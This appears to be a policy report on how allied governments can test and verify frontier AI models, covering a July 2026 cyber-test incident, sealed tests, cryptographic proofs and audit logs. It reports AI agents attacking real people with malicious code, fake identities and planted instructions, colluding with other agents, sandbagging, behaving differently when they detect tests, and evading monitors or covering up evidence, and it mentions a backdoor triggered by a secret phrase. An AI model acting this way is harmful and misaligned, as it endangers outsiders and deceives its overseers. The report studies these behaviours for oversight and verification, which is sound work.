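AISI researchers obtained a less encouraging result in the same year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, even when it examined the models' internals. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could raise false alarms. This training was the most effective tool, but it is a form of fine-tuning, which the experts in RUSI's workshops placed in the riskiest category of access.

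Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggested that the value of deeper access depends on the question, and AISI's 2026 results fit that pattern. AISI established from the model's actions alone that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network. An ally can therefore learn a lot about a model's abilities without seeing inside it, if the safeguards are off and the budget is generous. Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access is much stronger for questions about what a model would do, or why, than for questions about what it can do. AISI had to answer such questions about behavior and motive after one of its own tests went wrong.

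### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 across nine runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

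Most of them were part of one sustained effort. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to plant instructions that other AI tools might follow. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind.

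The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because a person was being careful.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, which helped remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August and asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

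AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training would not need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge appear impossible by legitimate means. This may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, but some misbehaved even with the right instructions.

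The incident shows that an allied reviewer can create risk. A British government body turned off an American company's safeguards, connected the model to the internet, and did not watch it closely enough to stop it from targeting strangers. If ten allied institutes ran similar tests, the same mistake could happen at any of them. Developers and their contractors have made similar mistakes, however, because the danger comes from running a capable model without its usual restraints, whoever runs it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet.

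AISI has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. Holders could reasonably make these measures a condition of access, though they may make tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. An agreement between allies should settle in advance who warns the victims, how quickly the tester must tell the developer, and who pays for any damage. Those questions would have been much more awkward if the malicious code had reached users in a third country.

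### Two investigations of the same transcripts

AISI and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and both published their findings on 23 October. They shared results as they worked, but each had evidence that the other lacked.

AISI held the records of the incident, which reversed the usual relationship between reviewer and holder. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI could also run OpenAI's models through the same situations, with their cyber classifiers off, to find out whether the problem was specific to Anthropic.

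Anthropic knew how it had trained Mythos 5 and had far more records of its models' behaviour than an outside institute did. While investigating the four earlier incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. No outside institute could have done this from a remote connection. Even so, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic found the missing transcripts when it went back through its files to assemble records to share with METR.

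AISI's main experiment tested whether Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about its target. During the incident, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, which the model reads before it continues. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, running each version of the summary 25 times.

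Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when asked directly, with only about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models also carried out attacks that they described as harmful when asked, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded.

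Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on with its task, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about the training process.

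Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ over why later Anthropic models behaved better. One explanation is that Anthropic improved its training, and the other is that the newer models were more likely to realise they were being tested. AISI would not confidently attribute the improvement to training. Anthropic is better placed to settle the question because it knows what it changed, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. An ally in AISI's position can identify the disagreement but needs the model holder's training records to resolve it.

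### Models that recognise a test

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
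|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that realises its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no consequences, which would lead the tester to overestimate the danger. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. The tester may instead underestimate the danger if the model realises that someone is checking its conduct and behaves better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of its runs, but the better-behaved Anthropic models that followed it did so much more often.

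Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model's output includes a claim to be in a simulation. In the July incident, the output included this claim and it was false. OpenAI has also found such claims in its models' output during genuine internal work, at a rate of 0.76%. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss an alarming result on the grounds that the model had detected the test.

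Good behaviour is harder to interpret. A tester can read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open area of research. Activations might in principle reveal it, which gives allies another reason to want some access to internals. More realistic tests would also help, but AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model was too good at recognising the simulation. Records of a model's ordinary use avoid the problem almost entirely, but only the holder has them.

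### Reading the holder's report instead

A government without a testing institute could ask to read the developer's own evaluation report. Such reports contain facts that a remote tester could not discover. For example, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of the model's full activity, including its reasoning, and a process that can block a model from internal use until it passes an alignment evaluation. A company's staff can also test a model for months, compare it with unreleased versions and draw on knowledge of its training.

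Someone who relies on a company's report instead of testing the model cannot choose which questions the report covers. OpenAI reports in its overview that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get round its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A Japanese official might want to know whether this holds for requests in Japanese, or against a method that Japanese police have recently encountered. If the report does not cover these points, the official can only ask. The official also cannot tell whether OpenAI left out an embarrassing result. AISI's own tests, by contrast, would have produced evidence against OpenAI's account if Astra had performed differently.

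An ally would do best to read the report first and then spend its few days of access on whatever remains unclear. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from the French national institute for AI evaluation for testers with limited resources. They should first establish which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then begin with quick tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. For a health ministry, the decision might be whether to take hospital systems offline before a new model's release, and four days of access could be enough to inform it.

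### What the network of institutes has agreed

NAAIMES has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed it and concentrated on the science of measurement. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first best-practice document, aimed at third-party evaluators.

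Much of the advice would make results easier for another government to trust. The document says evaluators should define what they are measuring before they begin, and record the exact model version, the provider, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. They should also keep complete logs as well as average scores, report how uncertain the results are, and disclose any sign that the model recognised the test. The document also recommends disabling internet access where a test does not need it.

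It pays particular attention to *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators should divide their test questions into separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their method to particular questions and overstate what the model can do. Keeping the sets separate protects the model's holder from such an inflated result. The ally also needs elicitation to be thorough, because a test that misses some of the model's abilities could falsely reassure it.

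Governments still have to decide how much of a result to share. In a companion article, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous details such as successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards. This suits a public report, but allied governments would need a separate, confidential channel for the withheld details because their own defenders may need them.

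The document covers only automated tests in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also refers evaluators to other sources for the difficulties of testing agents. Zero Energy and the July challenge both tested agents, so the members have not yet agreed on common practice for the work that produced AISI's most important findings of 2026. AISI says the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Even complete guidance would not oblige an American developer to let anyone test its models.

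## Running tests inside sealed computers

When AISI tests an American model remotely, it has to trust that the developer has connected the right one. The developer could also read the test questions, which would be a problem if they described a weakness in a British power station or if the developer trained its next model to pass them. A *sealed test* would address both problems. The model would answer the questions inside a protected computer that neither side can open, and the computer would release only an agreed result, much as an information barrier shows a warhead inspector only a green or red light.

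### Fingerprints and signed statements

A *commitment* is a published digital fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Suppose a tiny model has four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy fingerprint calculation starts from zero. For each weight in order, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Running total after | Original model | Second weight changed from 7 to 8 |
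|---|---|---|
| First weight | 12 | 12 |
| Second weight | 379 | 380 |
| Third weight | 812 | 843 |
| Fourth weight (the fingerprint) | 252 | 216 |

Each step builds on the last total, so a change to one weight carries through to the end. But the toy version is easy to cheat, because a second change can cancel the first. For example, the weights 12, 8, 30 and 41 also give 252. Real fingerprint functions such as SHA-256 scramble the data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, a number with 78 digits.

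If a holder publishes a model's fingerprint and later swaps in another model, the fingerprints will not match. Outsiders cannot recover the weights from the fingerprint because it is only 32 bytes long. If a file is short or predictable, someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the fingerprint, so the holder adds a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it.

*Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware identifying the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check signatures. When the chip starts, it calculates and signs the fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Suppose the two sides have agreed on test software with the fingerprint 481. If the holder altered the software to always report a pass, the signed fingerprint would no longer be 481, and the ally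 would know not to send its questions.

### The procedure step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a sealed test for auditors and AI companies. A version for a Japanese institute and an American developer might work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the institute publishes one to its questions. Neither can then change its material after learning something about the other's.
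2. Both sides read the source code of the *runner*, the software that will load the model, ask the questions and score the answers. They agree on what it may output and record its fingerprint.
3. The protected computer starts the runner and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only this computer has the private key that decrypts it. The computer issues an attestation covering the runner and the public key.
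4. Each side checks the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the institute sends the encrypted questions.
5. The computer decrypts both files and compares their fingerprints with the commitments. If they match, the runner tests the model in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that stops the test material from interfering with the rest of the system.
6. The computer releases the agreed result, such as "14 of 20 passed", with a second attestation that ties it to the model, the questions and the runner. It then wipes its memory.
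7. When the developer deploys the model, its servers calculate the fingerprint of the weights they load and stop if it differs from the tested one. They can attach an attestation to each reply, so that the institute can check which model produced it.

The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot check them for traps. Its main protection is the limit on outputs that both sides agree on in the second step.

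A list of questions is easier to run inside a sealed computer than a test of an agent. For a test like Zero Energy, the computer would have to contain the whole simulated network and every tool the agent might need, because the weights and the questions could both leak through an internet connection.

### Protected areas in commercial chips

Some commercial chips can already set aside a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, with encrypted memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's version, Nitro Enclaves, to test a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. They had to compress the weights to four bits each to fit them in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks.

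The sealed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from running the enclave on general-purpose processors, while the protection itself about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system on GPUs with built-in protection might cost as little as five times the normal price.

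A frontier model needs many GPUs working together, which protected GPUs could not do when Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025. Unless newer chips remove that limit, a developer would have to submit a compressed version. The sealed computer can attest that the compressed version came from the committed model, but the two may not perform equally well. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each could take in. An ally that tested a compressed model for dangerous abilities could easily underestimate those of the original.

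### A test cluster under joint control

The two governments could instead build a small data centre that both guard. They would choose the chips together, seal the racks, watch the building with their own cameras and open the doors only when both were present. The developer would bring in the weights, the ally would bring in its questions, and the two sides would wipe or destroy the drives afterwards.

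*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such *trusted clusters* among the things that states still have to build before they can verify rules on large-scale AI. The clusters would mainly re-run part of a developer's declared work to check that it gives the declared result, but a cluster that can safely hold a rival's model could also run an ally's tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", but suggests that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Allies should find that access easier to arrange than rivals would.

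A cluster could run a full-sized model at normal speed, so most of the cost would go on building and guarding it. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which gives some idea of the minimum size. Both sides would still depend on chips made by someone else, but a hidden flaw in a chip is less useful to a spy if the building has no outside connection and guards search everyone who leaves.

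The main obstacle is probably American reluctance to put the weights anywhere that a foreign government partly controls. Using a site on American soil, or inside the developer's own data centre, would ease that worry. But it would leave the ally's guards outnumbered, so the ally would need the power to stop a test and remove its questions if something looked wrong.

### Proofs that a computation was done correctly

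In the third approach, the holder runs the model on its own machines and attaches a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced the answer. This approach doesn't require trusted hardware.

Such a proof is practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose the holder claims that a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to blend columns:

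- In the second grid, the first column plus twice the second is 17 and 23. Multiplying the first grid by that column gives 63 and 143.
- In the claimed answer, the same blend is 19 + 2 × 22 = 63 and 43 + 2 × 50 = 143.

The two results agree. If the holder had written 23 instead of 22, the second result would have begun with 65 and would not have matched the first. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million.

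The holder must commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers, or it could invent errors that cancel out. Proof systems enforce this by making the holder commit to its intermediate results first, then deriving the random numbers from that commitment. A zero-knowledge version adds masking so that the checker never sees the weights.

These systems have improved quickly. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model. The paper's proposed method takes only milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a holder could not use it in that form.

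In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second, which takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time per token as running the model normally. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 20 seconds. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

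In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) notes that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and that by default each proof checks a single token of the reply. Sable, a competing system, can prove every token of a much longer reply. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. It required 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. But Sable does not hide the weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model, and at 6.4 cents each those proofs would cost about $1,200 to produce. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

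Neither system is ready for the kind of test AISI runs on agents. At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU would need more than ten days to process the 100 million tokens AISI allowed per attempt in The Last Ones. An agent could also do little with a memory of 1,024 tokens.

Proofs also protect only the holder's secrets, because the holder runs the model and so has to see the ally's questions. An ally could use a proof to confirm that the answers came from the tested model, but it would still need protected hardware or a joint cluster to keep its questions secret.

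### Comparing the three approaches

| | Protected areas in chips | Jointly controlled cluster | Proofs of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ally has to trust | The chip's manufacturer | Its own guards and engineers, and to some extent the chips | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Are the ally's questions hidden? | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the site is secure | No |
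| Cost compared with normal use | About 48 times in the prototype, perhaps 5 times on suitable GPUs | Close to normal, plus the cost of the site | 41 to 94 times |
| Size of model | 8 billion weights in the prototype | Whatever the cluster can hold | 400 billion weights with FlashProve |
| Maturity | Chips on sale, with a research prototype for audits | Proposal | Research prototypes |

FlashProve is notable because a leading laboratory, Anthropic, built it. But Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's model, which is a smaller step than letting a foreign institute test Claude. Baker and colleagues want AI companies and national institutes such as AISI to run pilots, followed by attempts to break the systems. In 2025 they expected that states could get round the technical methods until research advanced substantially.

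Interest has grown since then. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can check AI systems without unrestricted access to weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In December, David (in Somerville) still judged the technical tools unready for use in a treaty (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, 2026). David is not an expert, but the prototypes' limits support that judgment. Allies have an easier task than rivals verifying a treaty, and could reasonably start with a pilot on an older model whose theft would do little damage.

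### How a sealed test could fail

*The results could leak secrets.* A score out of 20 has 21 possible values, so it reveals less than five bits of information, while reporting each of the 20 results separately can reveal 20 bits. A thousand tests reported that way could release about 2,500 bytes, which is far too little to copy a model but enough for a page of text. A hostile tester might write a question that the model passes only if its hidden instructions begin with a letter before M, then narrow down the text letter by letter. Releasing only total scores and limiting the number of tests would make this much slower.

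Those limits would also make the test less informative. AISI needed full transcripts to work out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, and would have learned almost nothing from a total score. As a compromise, the sealed computer could save encrypted transcripts that open only with keys from both sides. The agreement could oblige the holder to use its key if a score passed a certain threshold. Even a failure to produce a result can reveal information. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that if a proof sometimes fails for reasons that depend on a model's hidden internal values, an observer can learn about those values by counting the failures.

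*The protected hardware could have flaws.* Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, interfere with the protected area while it runs, or trick the processor about where its memory is. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge attestations for tests that never took place. The party that houses the machine has the best opportunity to attack it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the attestation on NVIDIA's H100 is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a government could mount such an attack.

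The computer's location therefore matters a great deal. If it stays with the holder, a flaw could expose the ally's questions or let the holder fake a score, but it would not give the ally the weights. If it is in an allied country, a flaw could expose the weights, which nobody could undo. The holder's premises are the more sensible place for a first pilot because an ally can write new questions after a leak. Choosing the machine at random from a larger batch, as warhead inspectors could, would reduce the risk of faked scores.

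*The chip's designer could be on the model holder's side.* An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that controls the signing keys, and most of the relevant companies are American. Google designs both AI models and the chips they run on. The US government might also be able to compel a manufacturer to sign a false statement. Song adds that attestation for confidential-computing GPUs doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer using those chips would need a separate arrangement.

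Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware. Anyone faking a result would then have to fake it on all of the machines, but the weights would be exposed if any one machine was insecure, so the holder of the weights may well object. An ally could also try to check the chips themselves by comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research challenge.

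*The holder could use a different model from the one it committed to.* The servers in the last step of the procedure check only the weights they load, so they can't detect another model on machines outside the arrangement. To detect one, an ally would need an account of all the developer's computing power, and that account depends on the developer's logs.

A model with the right weights can still behave differently if the developer changes the instructions, tools or filters (such as the cyber classifiers that AISI switches off) around it. Song's proposed commitment therefore covers hidden instructions and the rules for choosing each token as well as the weights. The developer would have to publish a new commitment whenever it changed any of these.

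Another difficulty is that proofs of computation from FlashProve and Sable apply to a modified version of the model, which developers do not normally serve to customers. Both replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because tiny rounding differences between machines would otherwise make exact checks impossible. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model picks the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time.

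Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary arithmetic instead, with some allowance for rounding. But with the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Cutting the allowance to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computing. The software could also contain mistakes. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers have machine-checked proofs of its protocol but do not promise that the protocol, the paper and the running code all match.

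### Identity and safety

A matching fingerprint shows that two files are the same, and a valid proof shows that a particular file produced a particular answer. Neither shows that the model is safe or capable. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a checker accepts a proof whenever some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the answer under the declared design. A company could therefore declare an enormous model but commit to weights so simple that the model does almost no meaningful computation, and its proofs would still be valid.

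Deliberate deception would be harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trained a model to behave well unless a prompt contained a secret phrase. The tested and deployed copies would have the same fingerprint, the score would be genuine, and every attestation would be correct. A model might also detect more easily that it is being tested, because a sealed computer is an unusual environment.

The ally therefore depends on asking good questions, however good the seal is. Baker and colleagues similarly note that confirming that a model scored below an agreed limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger governments care about.

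Knowing a model's identity is still useful when a test finds something wrong. If a British institute discovered a dangerous flaw in the model with fingerprint 252, Japanese and Dutch officials could ask whether their hospitals or power companies were running that model. A product name would be a less reliable guide, because a developer can change the model without changing the name.

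## Audit logs and internal records

A sealed test can tie a result to one model at one moment. An ally needs the holder's records to find out what the holder did with that model over the next six months, or whether it trained another. Those records can reveal training methods, so the two governments have to agree on which records matter and how much of each a reviewer may read.

### Seven kinds of record

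The table lists the records an ally would probably want. The ratings are rough judgements about how much each record gives away.

| Record | What an ally could learn | What it reveals about methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | When each run took place, its size and which model came out | A lot: the settings, data mixture and order of stages amount to a recipe |
| Chip use | Whether declared work accounts for the machines | Some: the split between experiments and large runs shows where the developer expects progress |
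| Internal deployments | Which models staff and AI agents already use, and for what | Some: agents' tasks show which parts of research the developer has automated |
| Changes to safeguards | When someone weakened a filter, and who approved it | Little about training, but a lot about how to get past the filter |
| Incidents | What went wrong and how soon anyone noticed | Some: transcripts can contain internal code and research plans |
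| Access to weights | Who opened or copied the file | Almost nothing about training, but a thief could learn how the security works |
| Minutes of release decisions | What managers knew and which objections they overruled | Usually little, unless the discussion turns to future models |

Most of the secrets in each record are in a few fields. An entry for a training run might give the start date, the computing power used, the resulting model, the person who approved the run and the date of the first safety test. A Dutch official could use those five facts to check that a developer tested every large model before using it. The entry might also contain the data mixture, which the official does not need.

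A rival could still learn something from the numbers. For example, if a developer's models improved faster while its training runs stayed the same size, a rival would learn that the developer had found a better method, though not what it was.

For internal deployments, the most useful field may be the date a model becomes available to most of a company's employees, which Brinsa (2026) points to in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That date puts a model the company never released, which an ally would miss if it watched only product launches, on the same timeline as the company's public models.

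Reviewers need regular evidence that safeguards work, as well as a log of changes to them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. An official who looked only for decisions to weaken a safeguard could easily have missed the gap too. Weekly test results for each filter would have given the company and a reviewer a better chance of finding it.

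### How a chained log exposes later changes

In a *chained* log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 records that an engineer switched off a filter on 3 March, and a manager edits the entry in June. Its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 42. The manager can correct that copy, but this changes the fingerprint of entry 42, so the manager has to correct every later entry as well.

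The log's owner can rewrite the whole chain in seconds, so the chain offers little protection against the owner unless someone else holds a copy of a fingerprint. *Countersigning* provides that copy. Every evening, the developer could send its latest fingerprint to an institute in The Hague, which would date, sign and keep it. Because the fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point, if the developer rewrote its March entries in June, the new chain would not match the fingerprints in The Hague. The institute would learn nothing about what the entries contained.

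The developer can change an entry freely until the institute signs. A daily signature gives it up to 24 hours, which is long enough to alter the record of an incident, so an automatic signature every few minutes would be better. The developer should correct honest mistakes in a new entry and leave the old one in place.

The same technique can make redacted logs more trustworthy. The developer could fingerprint each field of an entry separately, adding a random number so that nobody could guess the hidden values from their fingerprints, and put those fingerprints in the chain. It could then show a reviewer the date and the approver while hiding the training settings. If a dispute arose later, the developer could reveal one setting, and the reviewer could use its fingerprint to check that it was the original.

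Only fingerprints would need to leave the developer's premises, which matters because attackers also target reviewers. METR, the non-profit evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

These checks can reveal that entry 41 was deleted, because the deletion breaks the chain, but they can't reveal an event that was never recorded. They also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Recording events automatically reduces the problem. For example, servers could block a model from loading until the log contained an entry for it, but this would work only on servers that had the feature.

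Records can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses of the kind that could let an agent's activity go unflagged. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Logs are poor evidence of an agent's work if the agent can edit them, and METR said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

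### Reading a random sample

A large developer's models may handle millions of sessions a day, where a session is one continuous piece of work by a user or an agent. No reviewer can read them all, but a random sample can reveal a fairly common problem.

Suppose that 0.1% of sessions break a rule, such as a ban on agents contacting outside computers, and a reviewer reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random. Each session has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 3,000 are clean is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. In general, if a share *p* of sessions break the rule and the reviewer reads *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

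The sample a reviewer needs depends on how rare violations are, and hardly at all on the total number of sessions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, a reviewer needs about 300 sessions if 1% break the rule, and about 30,000 if 0.01% do. The reviewer also has to recognise a violation on reading it. If 0.1% of sessions break the rule, a sample of 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one, but this falls to 78% if the reviewer notices only half of the violations.

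Sampling is nearly useless for finding rare disasters. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts when it investigated its models' attacks on real systems. If one of those transcripts had recorded a catastrophe, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 160,000 chance of including it. A reviewer looking for such an event should instead search for likely signs of it, such as connections to unfamiliar addresses, or start from reports by the people it affected.

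The formula also assumes that the log includes every session. If the developer leaves out every session that broke the rule, the reviewer will find no violations, however many sessions they read. The developer should also have its log countersigned before the reviewer picks the sample, since otherwise it could alter the chosen entries before the reviewer reads them.

### Do the logs explain all the chips?

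*Compute accounting* tests whether a log is complete by comparing the chip-hours it records with the chip-hours available. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 30 days provides 72 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 30). If the logs account for 70 million, the reviewer must ask about the other 2 million.

The gap may have an ordinary explanation, since chips break down, wait for data and stand idle during maintenance. A gap of under 3% is not suspicious in itself. But 2 million chip-hours equals nearly 2,800 chips running nonstop for a month, and the developer should be able to show repair records or idle readings for most of those hours.

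The amount of unexplained chip time allies can tolerate depends on which activity they are worried about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. If the violation is an undeclared training run of 20 million chip-hours, a gap of 2 million in one month's records is far too small. The same gap every month would be enough in ten months, so reviewers need to keep a running total.

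A dishonest developer would probably hide the gap. It could inflate every declared job by just under 3%, turning the 70 million chip-hours into 72 million on paper. Baker and colleagues describe two checks that would make this harder. Power meters and similar sensors could give an independent estimate of how much work the chips did. Re-running parts of declared jobs on a trusted cluster would show whether they need as much computing as the developer said.

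Neither check is precise enough yet to rely on alone. If meter-based estimates of activity are accurate only to within 5%, they cannot confirm or rule out a 3% discrepancy. Baker and colleagues list the sensors and methods for predicting a job's expected power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Another option is to limit what the chips can do, which leaves the reviewer less to check. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. The reviewer would inspect the cabling and not need to see any code.

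All of this covers only the data centres that the ally knows about. The same work recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and several modest sites can now train a model together. The ally could reasonably start with an American developer's purchase orders, rental contracts and electricity bills.

Compute accounting also misses events that use hardly any computing, such as an engineer switching off a safeguard or a board overruling its safety team. A reviewer can only learn whether the log omits such events by asking people.

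### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Both are simple, have precedents and could start soon. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Interviews work best alongside the records. A reviewer might ask three engineers separately which model they used in May, then compare their answers with the deployment log. If two of them name a model missing from the log, the reviewer has found an omission that no fingerprint could expose. The developer should not choose all the interviewees or sit in on every interview.

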